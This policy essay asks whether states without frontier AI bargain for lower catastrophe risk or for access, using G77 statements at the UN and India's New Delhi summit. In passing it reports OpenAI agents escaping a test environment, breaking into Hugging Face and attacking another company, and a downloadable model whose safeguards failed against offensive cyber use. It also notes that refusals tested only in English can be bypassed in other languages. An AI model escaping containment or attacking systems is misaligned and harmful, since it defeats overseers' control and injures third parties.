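# What states outside the AI race ask for: lower catastrophe risk or access to the technology

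## Who the non-developer states are and what they could bargain with

A handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many researchers and some governments worry about catastrophe risk, the danger that these systems could cause mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because someone misuses them or because they act against their developers' intentions. An engineered pandemic would reach countries that never trained a model, and so would a cyber-attack like the one OpenAI's models carried out on another company during a test in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

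States outside the race seem likely to favor caution, because they would share the harm of a catastrophe and gain least from the race. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the AI strategy of middle powers, said in an interview with Tom Reed that countries without their own frontier models will, by default, take on all the risk and capture very little of the benefit. Some people who want developers to take fewer risks hope these states will use their votes, markets, money and legitimacy to make that happen, and a few have proposed coalitions to do so.

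One could instead expect these states to ask for access to the technology. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) observes that much domestic AI policy outside the frontier aims at a fair share of the gains, which for many governments is "the more pressing half of the question". A government in that position would use its influence to get chips, and might see slowing the technology as another way of being left behind. India, Brazil, the members of the African Union, the Gulf monarchies and the Group of 77 and China (G77, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations, with China joining its statements) have all negotiated over AI, so their record can help to decide between the two expectations.

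### Where the line runs

The developer states are the United States and China. Every other country is a non-developer, including those whose companies build smaller models. The gap is clearest in compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington-based Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a higher joint figure of 90%, but that figure is based on a June 2025 count of AI chip clusters.

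Companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A state that wants more caution may have to influence a company as well as the government with authority over it.

The count of models looks much the same. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States has 50 notable models for 2025, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. South Korea's five do not make it a developer state, because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier" and a model counts towards a country if any of its authors works there. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, for a technical advance, historical significance or a high citation rate.

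Schwab and colleagues use a more precise test, under which a state hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. Published estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below that threshold at the end of July 2026. The compute used to train leading models keeps rising, so a company that crosses the threshold in a few years may still be well behind.

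Among the states that matter most here, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are hard to classify as non-developers. India has 11 government-backed projects to build its own AI capacity, more than any other country, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Two of them produced the Sarvam and Param2 models, which India presented at its AI summit in February 2026. But CNAS also judges that every national model of this kind, trained from scratch, lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Hardware is also a constraint. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has roughly 34,000 AI chips, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Stanford HAI estimates the world's total as equivalent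 to 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, so even if all the programme's chips were H100s, they would make up about 0.2% of that total.

The UAE has plenty of money for hardware. On CNAS's figures, it and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed in national AI projects. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, scored the UAE at 17.3 out of 25, which The National (2026) reported as just short of the rank of "frontier AI power". Yet the UAE's data centres run on American chips, and ORF Middle East notes that the country also depends on the firms that operate those data centres. The UAE and Japan both count as non-developers, but they have more to trade than Kenya or Paraguay. They also have greater ambitions, which would suffer if a rule froze the present ranking.

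The list of developers is unlikely to grow soon. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers will build their own frontier systems, because they would need capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for it all. In the interview with Reed, he favours a joint attempt by allied democracies, costing about $500 billion over four years.

Woodward and Rogoyski divide states into "producer" and "dependent", which is close to the division between developers and non-developers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) covers historically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. That group leaves out Germany and Japan, which don't build frontier AI, and the paper has to treat China as an exception within it.

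### What they could grant or withhold

Leverage is something a state can grant or withhold that a developer or a developer state wants. A country can own something valuable and still have no leverage over OpenAI or Washington if neither wants it.

Every state can bargain with votes and legitimacy. Each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, also gives every government an equal seat, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. A developer state needs those votes if it wants the world to endorse its approach, but Assembly resolutions do not bind companies.

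Access to a larger market is worth more to developers, so India or Brazil can set terms for selling AI to its hospitals, banks and ministries and expect developers to consider them. Schwab and colleagues' review of the literature shows disagreement over whether such terms would change the model itself. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, in which case a strict market gets better documents but no reduction in risk. But some safety measures apply to the model as a whole, and a developer may find it cheaper to adopt them worldwide than to keep separate versions. The argument is still largely hypothetical outside Europe, because among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated.

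Some states can offer data-centre sites and energy, which appeal directly to developers. Chatham House, the London think tank, thinks it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuel, and Canada, Finland and Sweden have cold air that cuts cooling costs.

Fewer of these states can offer capital. The UAE's investment company MGX helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, according to ORF Middle East. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists sovereign investment capacity among the reasons the UAE and Saudi Arabia became early partners of the United States. An investor can attach conditions to its money, but it also profits when the project is built quickly, so it has a reason not to ask for delays.

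Minerals give several African and Latin American states less bargaining power than they seem to, because a state that only mines ore has less to withhold than one that refines it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, attributes the power to coerce to a country with a near-monopoly over refining, which can refuse export licences. Still, the United States cares about supply, and by Brookings' count it has gathered 24 signatories in Pax Silica, a group for cooperation on chips, critical minerals and energy.

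The last kind of leverage is the choice between American and Chinese suppliers. According to CNAS, most national model projects with a disclosed base adapt a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, and three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Chinese bases were rare before 2025 but are now used in six countries, including Egypt, Uganda and the UAE. CNAS concludes that Washington should make access to American technology more predictable, which is some evidence that people in Washington take the threat to buy elsewhere seriously. A government may be able to use this threat only once. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a possible future in which the great powers grant AI access under exclusive deals, in exchange for resources and manufacturing capacity. A state that signed such a deal could no longer threaten to switch suppliers.

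Developer states can also withhold access, so a government that threatens to shut out a developer risks losing the technology. The United States used this leverage in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days.

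In principle, a state can use any of this leverage to bargain for caution or for access. The advice states receive tends to favour access. Chatham House, for example, advises middle powers that align with a superpower to use their location, markets and energy to secure infrastructure investment and written guarantees of access.

### Four kinds of demand

Most of what governments ask for falls into four kinds. The sample sentences below are invented, in the style of a UN text or summit declaration.

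| Kind of demand | What the government wants | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Chips, computing power, models, data, money, training or technology transfer | "Developed countries should provide developing countries with affordable computing power and open models." |
| Inclusion | A seat or a vote where others make the rules for AI | "All States shall participate on an equal footing in any body that sets standards for artificial intelligence." |
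| Protective | Rules against nearer harms such as bias, fraud, fake images or the taking of data | "Companies should label synthetic images and compensate creators for the use of their works." |
| Restraint | That developers test, delay, limit or stop the building or release of frontier AI | "Developers shall not release a system above the agreed capability threshold before independent experts have tested it." |

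Of the four kinds of demand, only a demand for restraint is a direct request for something that would lower catastrophe risk. A state can declare its support for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" while making any of the four, so its use of the word "safety" doesn't show which one it is making.

Some demands can be for access, restraint or both. A government that asks for help testing models is seeking access if it wants training, software and a laboratory. The United Nations calls this capacity building, meaning help with skills, institutions and infrastructure. If the government also wants a failed test to delay a release, it is asking for restraint. At present, a bad result usually has no consequences. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample was created without the power to act on its findings.

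A demand that developers stop their models from producing sexual images of children is another mixed case. It is protective because the harm is near-term, but it also reaches the developer before release because the remedy lies in the model's training data and safety tuning. It counts as both, but it should not be read as a sign of concern about catastrophe.

Access and restraint can also conflict. A government that asks for freely downloadable models is asking for something that nobody can withdraw after release. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

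### Telling a wish from a bargain

Four questions apply to every case, from the G77's resolutions to the Gulf's chip deals: what the government asked for, what it made conditional on the response to that request, what it gave, and what it got.

Diplomats call it issue linkage when a government makes a concession on one matter conditional on a concession on another. For example, a Gulf state could offer an American developer two gigawatts of power on the condition that outside experts test every model before it runs there. If the developer refused, the state's choice to walk away or sign without the condition would show whether it valued testing at least as much as the revenue it would lose.

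A speech reveals much less. A minister can call for access, a seat at the table, protection and restraint within five minutes, and gives up nothing by adding the fourth. A line may be meant for a domestic audience or come from a draft that forty delegations had already agreed. The speaker may still be sincere, but the speech cannot show which demand the government would keep if it had to drop three.

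Rankings are somewhat better evidence, because respondents have to choose what comes first. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. That fits the expectation that states put access before caution. But governments give up nothing by ranking one goal above another, and ITU gave a single result for all governments, so it is unclear how much non-developers differ from the rest.

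The test has weaknesses. A small state may strongly want restraint and still attach no conditions, because a threat it cannot carry out would only lose it goodwill. Governments also keep some terms secret. Even when a state gave something and got something, the two may be unrelated, since a company may have planned to build the data centre anyway. The strongest evidence is therefore a publicly stated condition and a sign that the other side acted because of it.

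## The Group of 77 at the United Nations

At the United Nations, most non-developer states state their joint position on AI through the G77. Developing countries founded the bloc at a UN trade conference in 1964 to bargain over economic matters, and one member at a time speaks for the group (Iraq in 2025, Uruguay in 2026). A joint statement has to suit more than a hundred governments, so it shows what they can all agree to ask for, though individual members may want more or something else.

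### From consensus to a divided vote

The General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the March resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China led the July resolution, which urges the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI. It had 140 backers, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

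That year governments also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* traces the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to a promise in the Compact. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create both the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

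Iraq's delegate told the Assembly that day that the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. According to the UN record of the meeting, he warned other delegations not to mistake this for a compromise on capacity building or meaningful participation. So the bloc gave something up to get the two bodies, but he didn't say what, and he didn't make its concessions conditional on getting something later in return.

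The consensus broke in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, and Uruguay expressed the G77's regret that anyone had called a vote (UN, 2026). China and many American allies voted in favor. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026).

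Her objection weakens the bloc's main leverage, its votes. The Trump administration doesn't want the UN to have any role here, so the G77 has little to withhold from it, though China has more use for those votes.

### What the bloc asked for in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* notes that they were not negotiating a binding treaty. Asking for something in Geneva was therefore easy and committed nobody, so the meeting is useful for seeing what the bloc would ask for when limited only by what its members agreed on. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safe AI among the official themes, so a request for restraint would have been on topic.

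In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It then set out four priorities:

1. Capacity building should become permanent and go beyond isolated training courses, to universities, research centres and regulators. Technology transfer and fair access to data should come with it.
2. Governments should put voluntary financing for this work into practice.
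3. The Dialogue should lead to implementation, by helping countries find partners, technical cooperation and expertise.
4. The UN's various bodies should work coherently, so that the Panel's evidence informs policy and policy leads to practical support.

The group turned to safety near the end, recognising the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and calling transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential. In the next sentence, it asked for concrete support so that every country can apply these principles. It then said it would judge the Dialogue by "whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships".

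Counting each distinct request once gives twelve. Eight are demands for access:

- support for national data systems;
- an end to the gaps in computing power, energy and skills;
- permanent capacity building;
- technology transfer;
- financing;
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships;
- UN agencies that turn policy into practical help;
- support for applying the safety principles.

The Group of 77 makes four demands, none of them for restraint. Two are for inclusion. The group wants every country to take part in developing and governing AI, and it wants a UN process centred on member states. The other two are protective. One concerns the integrity of information and tolerance online, and the other concerns principles ranging from transparency to safeguards against bias.

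Someone else might merge a few of the access requests, or move UN coherence to the inclusion category, but would find it harder to identify a demand for restraint. The best candidate is "human oversight", which could equally mean that people must be able to stop a frontier system or that an official checks an automated decision on a welfare claim. The group did not specify which. It proposed no test before release, no capability threshold and no delay, and it made no request to the companies that build frontier AI.

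"Access" in this statement also includes shaping the technology, as well as using finished products. Uruguay's delegation said the next divide would increasingly concern the capacity to shape AI, which includes developing it. A government that wants to develop AI has a reason to distrust limits on development, since they might take effect just as its own companies start to catch up.

The G77 also drew selectively on the Panel's preliminary report. The Panel's mandate covers risks, but the group cited only the report's findings on concentration, unequal access and the danger of reinforcing inequality. It said developing countries had "consistently raised" these concerns.

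The bloc had made two earlier statements while the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, were planning the Dialogue. The January 2026 statement is general, while the April 2026 statement responds to a draft programme and is much more specific.

| Kind of demand | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Finance, capacity building, technology transfer, help to build and scale up their own AI | Finance, including the proposed Global Fund on AI; uses in farming, schools and health; discussion of sanctions | Permanent capacity building, finance, technology transfer, data, computing power, partnerships |
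| Inclusion | A Dialogue led by governments that takes developing countries' needs into account | Travel support, more time for ministers, no overlapping sessions, a central role for the UN | A part for every country in governing AI, with member states at the centre |
| Protective | Better understanding of how to make AI ethical, reliable and explainable | Discussion of jobs, of energy, water and minerals, and of the accountability of technology companies | Information integrity, transparency, human oversight, safeguards against bias |
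| Restraint | None | None | None |

The protective demands changed most. In April the group wanted the Dialogue to discuss the effects of data centres on energy and water, the mining of critical minerals in the Global South, the labour market and the accountability of technology platforms. By July it had dropped jobs and minerals and had reduced its environmental request to the phrase "environmentally responsible". In July it also used the word "safe" to describe AI, which it had not done in January or April, but the phrase containing that word goes back at least to the American resolution of 2024. Some of these changes arose because in April the group was commenting on an agenda.

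The Geneva statement also came a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, so it could not have been a response to the break-in. At the Assembly's general debate in September, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some states then went further than the G77 had in July, in the debate around the Security Council's September meeting on frontier AI.

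### What it obtained

The G77 got much of its language into the co-chairs' conclusions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises the four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs identified after the Dialogue. One is that unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits from AI, so sustained investment and capacity building are essential. Another is that AI can help development, provided that countries build "capacity, not access alone", which is close to the G77's own argument. The other two are human rights, with particular attention to children, and international cooperation, for which the co-chairs called the UN a distinctive platform. ODET's summary lists no point of convergence on testing or delaying frontier models.

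Funding has come more slowly. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion in his speech at India's AI summit. According to the UN text of the speech, the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems, and he noted that the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In April the G77 complained that the fund was missing from the Dialogue's draft programme. In its July statement, the group asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not mention the fund by name.

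The reason for that change isn't public. A bloc that hopes for donations may prefer wording that lets donors choose the form. Developing countries were still interested in the fund. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called for it at the same Dialogue in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). On 25 September, Guterres was still telling G77 foreign ministers that their support was important for establishing it. WAM's report on that meeting, *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026), mentions no contribution from any government.

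The largest sum came from outside the UN. In September the Gates Foundation promised $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, a third of the fund's target. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, relaying the Associated Press, breaks it down into about $400 million each for education and health and about $100 million each for agriculture and for data in poorly served languages. The money would help with several things the G77 asked for. But the foundation decides where it goes, and the breakdown has no separate item for the computing power that governments would need to train their own models.

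Also in the autumn, Russia introduced a draft resolution. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

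The draft supports the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. It also calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against a monopoly of AI by a handful of companies and states, as Vedomosti reports. That warning is not a call for restraint, because the usual remedy for a monopoly is more competitors. If more companies built frontier AI, any safety rule would have to cover more actors.

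The vote is poor evidence of how many states share these aims. On the same day the committee approved a draft on trade and development with 134 votes in favor, so 79 is far fewer than developing countries can gather. Some governments may have disliked the sponsor more than the content. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov accused Western states of using tricks to delay decisions, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that they resisted technology sharing most. But Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. The United States did object to the substance, saying that the draft favored particular technologies.

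Zambia, a G77 member, said it abstained because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027. Its objection was unrelated to Russia or safety. In April, seven months before the abstention, the G77 had asked for help with travel and for a timetable without overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small.

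The Panel may matter more for catastrophe risk than anything the bloc asked for in July. G77 members supported it so that they could take part in governing AI on fairer terms. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Panel's experts had by September described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and coordinated an attack. Governments without their own AI laboratories now have a public source of information on loss of control over AI that is not run by a company or a state that develops the technology.

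### China's place in the bloc

China joins the G77's statements while its companies build frontier AI. It also offers developing countries much of what the group asks for. Its July 2024 resolution was about access, and according to Mills, it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries in July 2026. In Geneva, on the eve of the Dialogue, Fudan University in Shanghai announced a UN-promoted network for capacity building. Chinese companies supply the open models that several governments have used to build their own.

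Beijing has commercial as well as diplomatic reasons for this generosity. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis that found American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. The market has changed since, but a company with such a small share gains a lot if ministries and universities abroad learn to work with its models.

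A demand for restraint would conflict with these offers. If the G77 asked developers to hold back dangerous models until outsiders had tested them, the demand would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. It would also threaten the supply of open models, which nobody can recall after release. China would have to agree to a joint statement that limited its own companies and made its offer to the other signatories less attractive, and those signatories would be asking for less than China offers them.

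Washington would also have an easy answer to any demand for restraint made in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". Lovelace objected that authoritarian regimes might influence the Panel, and an American official could say the same of the demand, even if Kenya or Uruguay had drafted it.

China's presence in the bloc doesn't rule out restraint, however. At the Security Council in September, its representative called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews, while the American representative rejected global governance. If Beijing wanted binding limits on both China and the United States, it would find a large and sympathetic audience in the G77. The bloc's members are also free to differ from China. Most were not among the first 29 signatories of China's new organisation, and Paraguay has voted with the United States both times.

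China is not to blame for all of the bloc's silence, because groups that do not negotiate with Beijing had similar priorities. Lean describes a joint statement that two networks of civil-society organisations from developing countries published before the Dialogue. The networks asked for a global facility for public computing power and for locally led AI models in the South. Because they did not need diplomatic consensus, they could also go further than any G77 text, and they invoked the precautionary principle and called for a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights. Their examples, however, were remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, which are nearer harms than a frontier model escaping its developers' control.

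### The group's reply

The G77 answers those who find its safety passage thin by arguing that principles mean little to a state that cannot apply them. A ministry can write "human oversight" into a regulation, but it cannot enforce the rule if nobody there understands the system a hospital has bought. This is why the group said in Geneva that governance alone is not enough, and why it wants capacity building for regulators as well as laboratories.

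This argument is convincing for domestic rules but less so for frontier AI, where the developer would do most of the work. A government does not need its own laboratory to ask OpenAI or Moonshot to delay a model until independent experts have tested it. The G77 could have made that request alongside its request for money, and neither would have weakened the other on paper. The proposed fund would also do little to close this gap, since Guterres described its purpose as basic capacity and did not mention testing models.

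The group's argument would be stronger if it were about trust. A state without experts must accept the word of American, British or Chinese testers, and may fear that they will call a model unsafe when it threatens their own countries' companies. The South Centre came closest to this argument in Geneva, when it asked that developing countries take a substantive part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and gain the institutions to test and verify AI systems. Those are requests for inclusion and access, but a country that obtained both could judge a frontier model for itself and would have firmer grounds for demanding that its developer wait. The South Centre, however, said the purpose of the testing was to direct AI towards sustainable development.

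## India and the New Delhi summit

India had far more say as host of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 than it has in the G77, where it is one of more than a hundred governments. The summit was the fourth in a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The series runs outside the United Nations, and each host chooses the themes and leads the drafting of a declaration. The New Delhi declaration is therefore good evidence of what a large non-developer state prioritizes when it sets the agenda.

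### How severe risk left the declarations

The first summit was about the dangers of frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. India, China and the United States took part. The expectation that developers test their models is a mild demand for restraint, but the declaration sets no consequence for a model that fails.

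The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more precise language, published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration. India did not sign it, but joined 26 other countries and the EU in a separate statement by ministers. The ministers recognised that a frontier model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

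The Paris statement of February 2025, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), contains no thresholds and only one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. India signed the statement and was one of nine founders of a platform to support shared data, compute and training for AI in the public interest. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

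The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "frontier". "Risk" or "risks" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley text and once in the Paris statement. The closest the governments at New Delhi came to mentioning risk was to note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

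*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection by Singh, Ranjan and colleagues from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a conversation about existential risk that "progressively broadened" on its way to New Delhi. "Broadened" is generous, because existential risk disappeared from the summit declarations altogether. India did not start this change, since severe risk was already missing from the declaration at France's earlier summit in Paris.

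India may have left severe risk out of the New Delhi declaration to win American support. The United States refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. The draft that the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) put before member states on 10 February is almost identical to the final text, so the two sides must have made any such trade by then. However, the Paris statement had no passage on severe risk either, and the United States still refused to sign it, which weakens this explanation.

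India's record suggests that reducing catastrophe risk is a low priority for it, more than something it opposes. India accepted strong language on catastrophe when the British and South Korean hosts wanted it, but did without that language when it hosted the New Delhi summit. Accepting the language had required little of India, because it had no frontier developer that would have to pass a test.

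### The seven pillars

The declaration has seven themes, which India called chakras. Under each, the governments recognised a general aim and pointed to one or more initiatives that countries may join or use.

| Pillar | What the governments favoured | Main initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to develop and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
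| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and benchmarks |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
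| Access for social empowerment | Use of AI to widen access to services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | AI literacy, retraining and the training of officials | Guiding principles for reskilling |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Guiding principles on efficient AI |

Nearly all of the New Delhi declaration's pillars concern access, but the demand for it is also weak. The governments recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", but they did not mention chips or computing power, say who would pay, or set an amount. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, at least once under every pillar. Countries that endorsed the declaration took on no duty to share data centres or test models.

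The governments shifted responsibility for security toward the companies. At Bletchley they had expected frontier developers to meet a special standard, but in New Delhi they welcomed "industry-led voluntary measures", which leave each developer to decide what to do. The Trusted AI Commons could still help a regulator with few staff, because anyone can use and adapt its tools.

Ministers were more forthcoming about risks in speeches. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, told the opening session that once countries had harnessed AI's benefits, "we must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). He still put the benefits first, and the declaration did not include the collective solutions he called for.

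The declaration's mild text attracted a wide range of governments, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 88 endorsers as of 21 February, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 92, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

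Many people from developing countries saw the change of subject as overdue. In a May 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, Aishwarya Narayanan and a co-author argue that the growing number of high-level AI meetings had marginalised developing countries' priorities, and that New Delhi showed how to put them at the centre. This is a fair complaint about Bletchley, where a small group of mostly rich countries chose the subject, and it explains why India added access to the agenda. But adding access did not require dropping severe risk, since the Seoul ministers had discussed biological weapons, equal benefits and help for developing countries in one document.

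### What the companies promised

India also obtained two promises from AI companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading frontier developers and Indian firms endorsed them. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian firms.

Under the first commitment, companies study how people use their systems and publish anonymous, aggregated findings, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline. Under the second, companies test how well their models work in under-represented languages and cultural settings, using tools and methods of their choice. In its brief, the South Centre expects them to report through the Hiroshima AI Process, a transparency scheme that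 is also voluntary.

A company could honour both commitments and still train a model of any size and release it regardless of the test results. The companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul had gone further, at least on paper, by promising to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The language commitment might still reduce risk a little. If a company tests its model's refusals only in English, a user may get help with a weapon by asking in another language. Testing in Hindi or Swahili would find the gap, provided it covers refusals as well as the quality of ordinary answers. The Indian government presented the commitment mainly as a way to make AI work well for more people. Tech Policy Press's *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* credits it to years of work by language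 researchers and civil-society groups, and calls it a large step forward even though nobody can enforce it.

These promises were also easy to make. A company that wants Indian customers already has a reason to make its model work in Indian languages, and Anthropic announced at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. India used developers' interest in its market to ask for better products and more information.

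Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell hoped the commitments would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and other dangers "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome reflected none of this.

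### The investment pledges

Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology in India over two years. Much of that would come from Indian companies. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035. These pledges total $210 billion, but they run well past Vaishnaw's two years, so they cannot be compared directly with his figure.

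Foreign companies announced smaller or less specific plans. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030; it had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out AI computing. OpenAI became the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, and the chipmaker AMD agreed with TCS to install up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity.

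India had a chance to make safety testing a condition of each of these deals. Nolan's account of the pledges includes no such condition. Private contracts may contain unannounced terms, but a government that wanted credit for a safety condition would have had good reason to announce it at its own AI summit.

### Pax Silica

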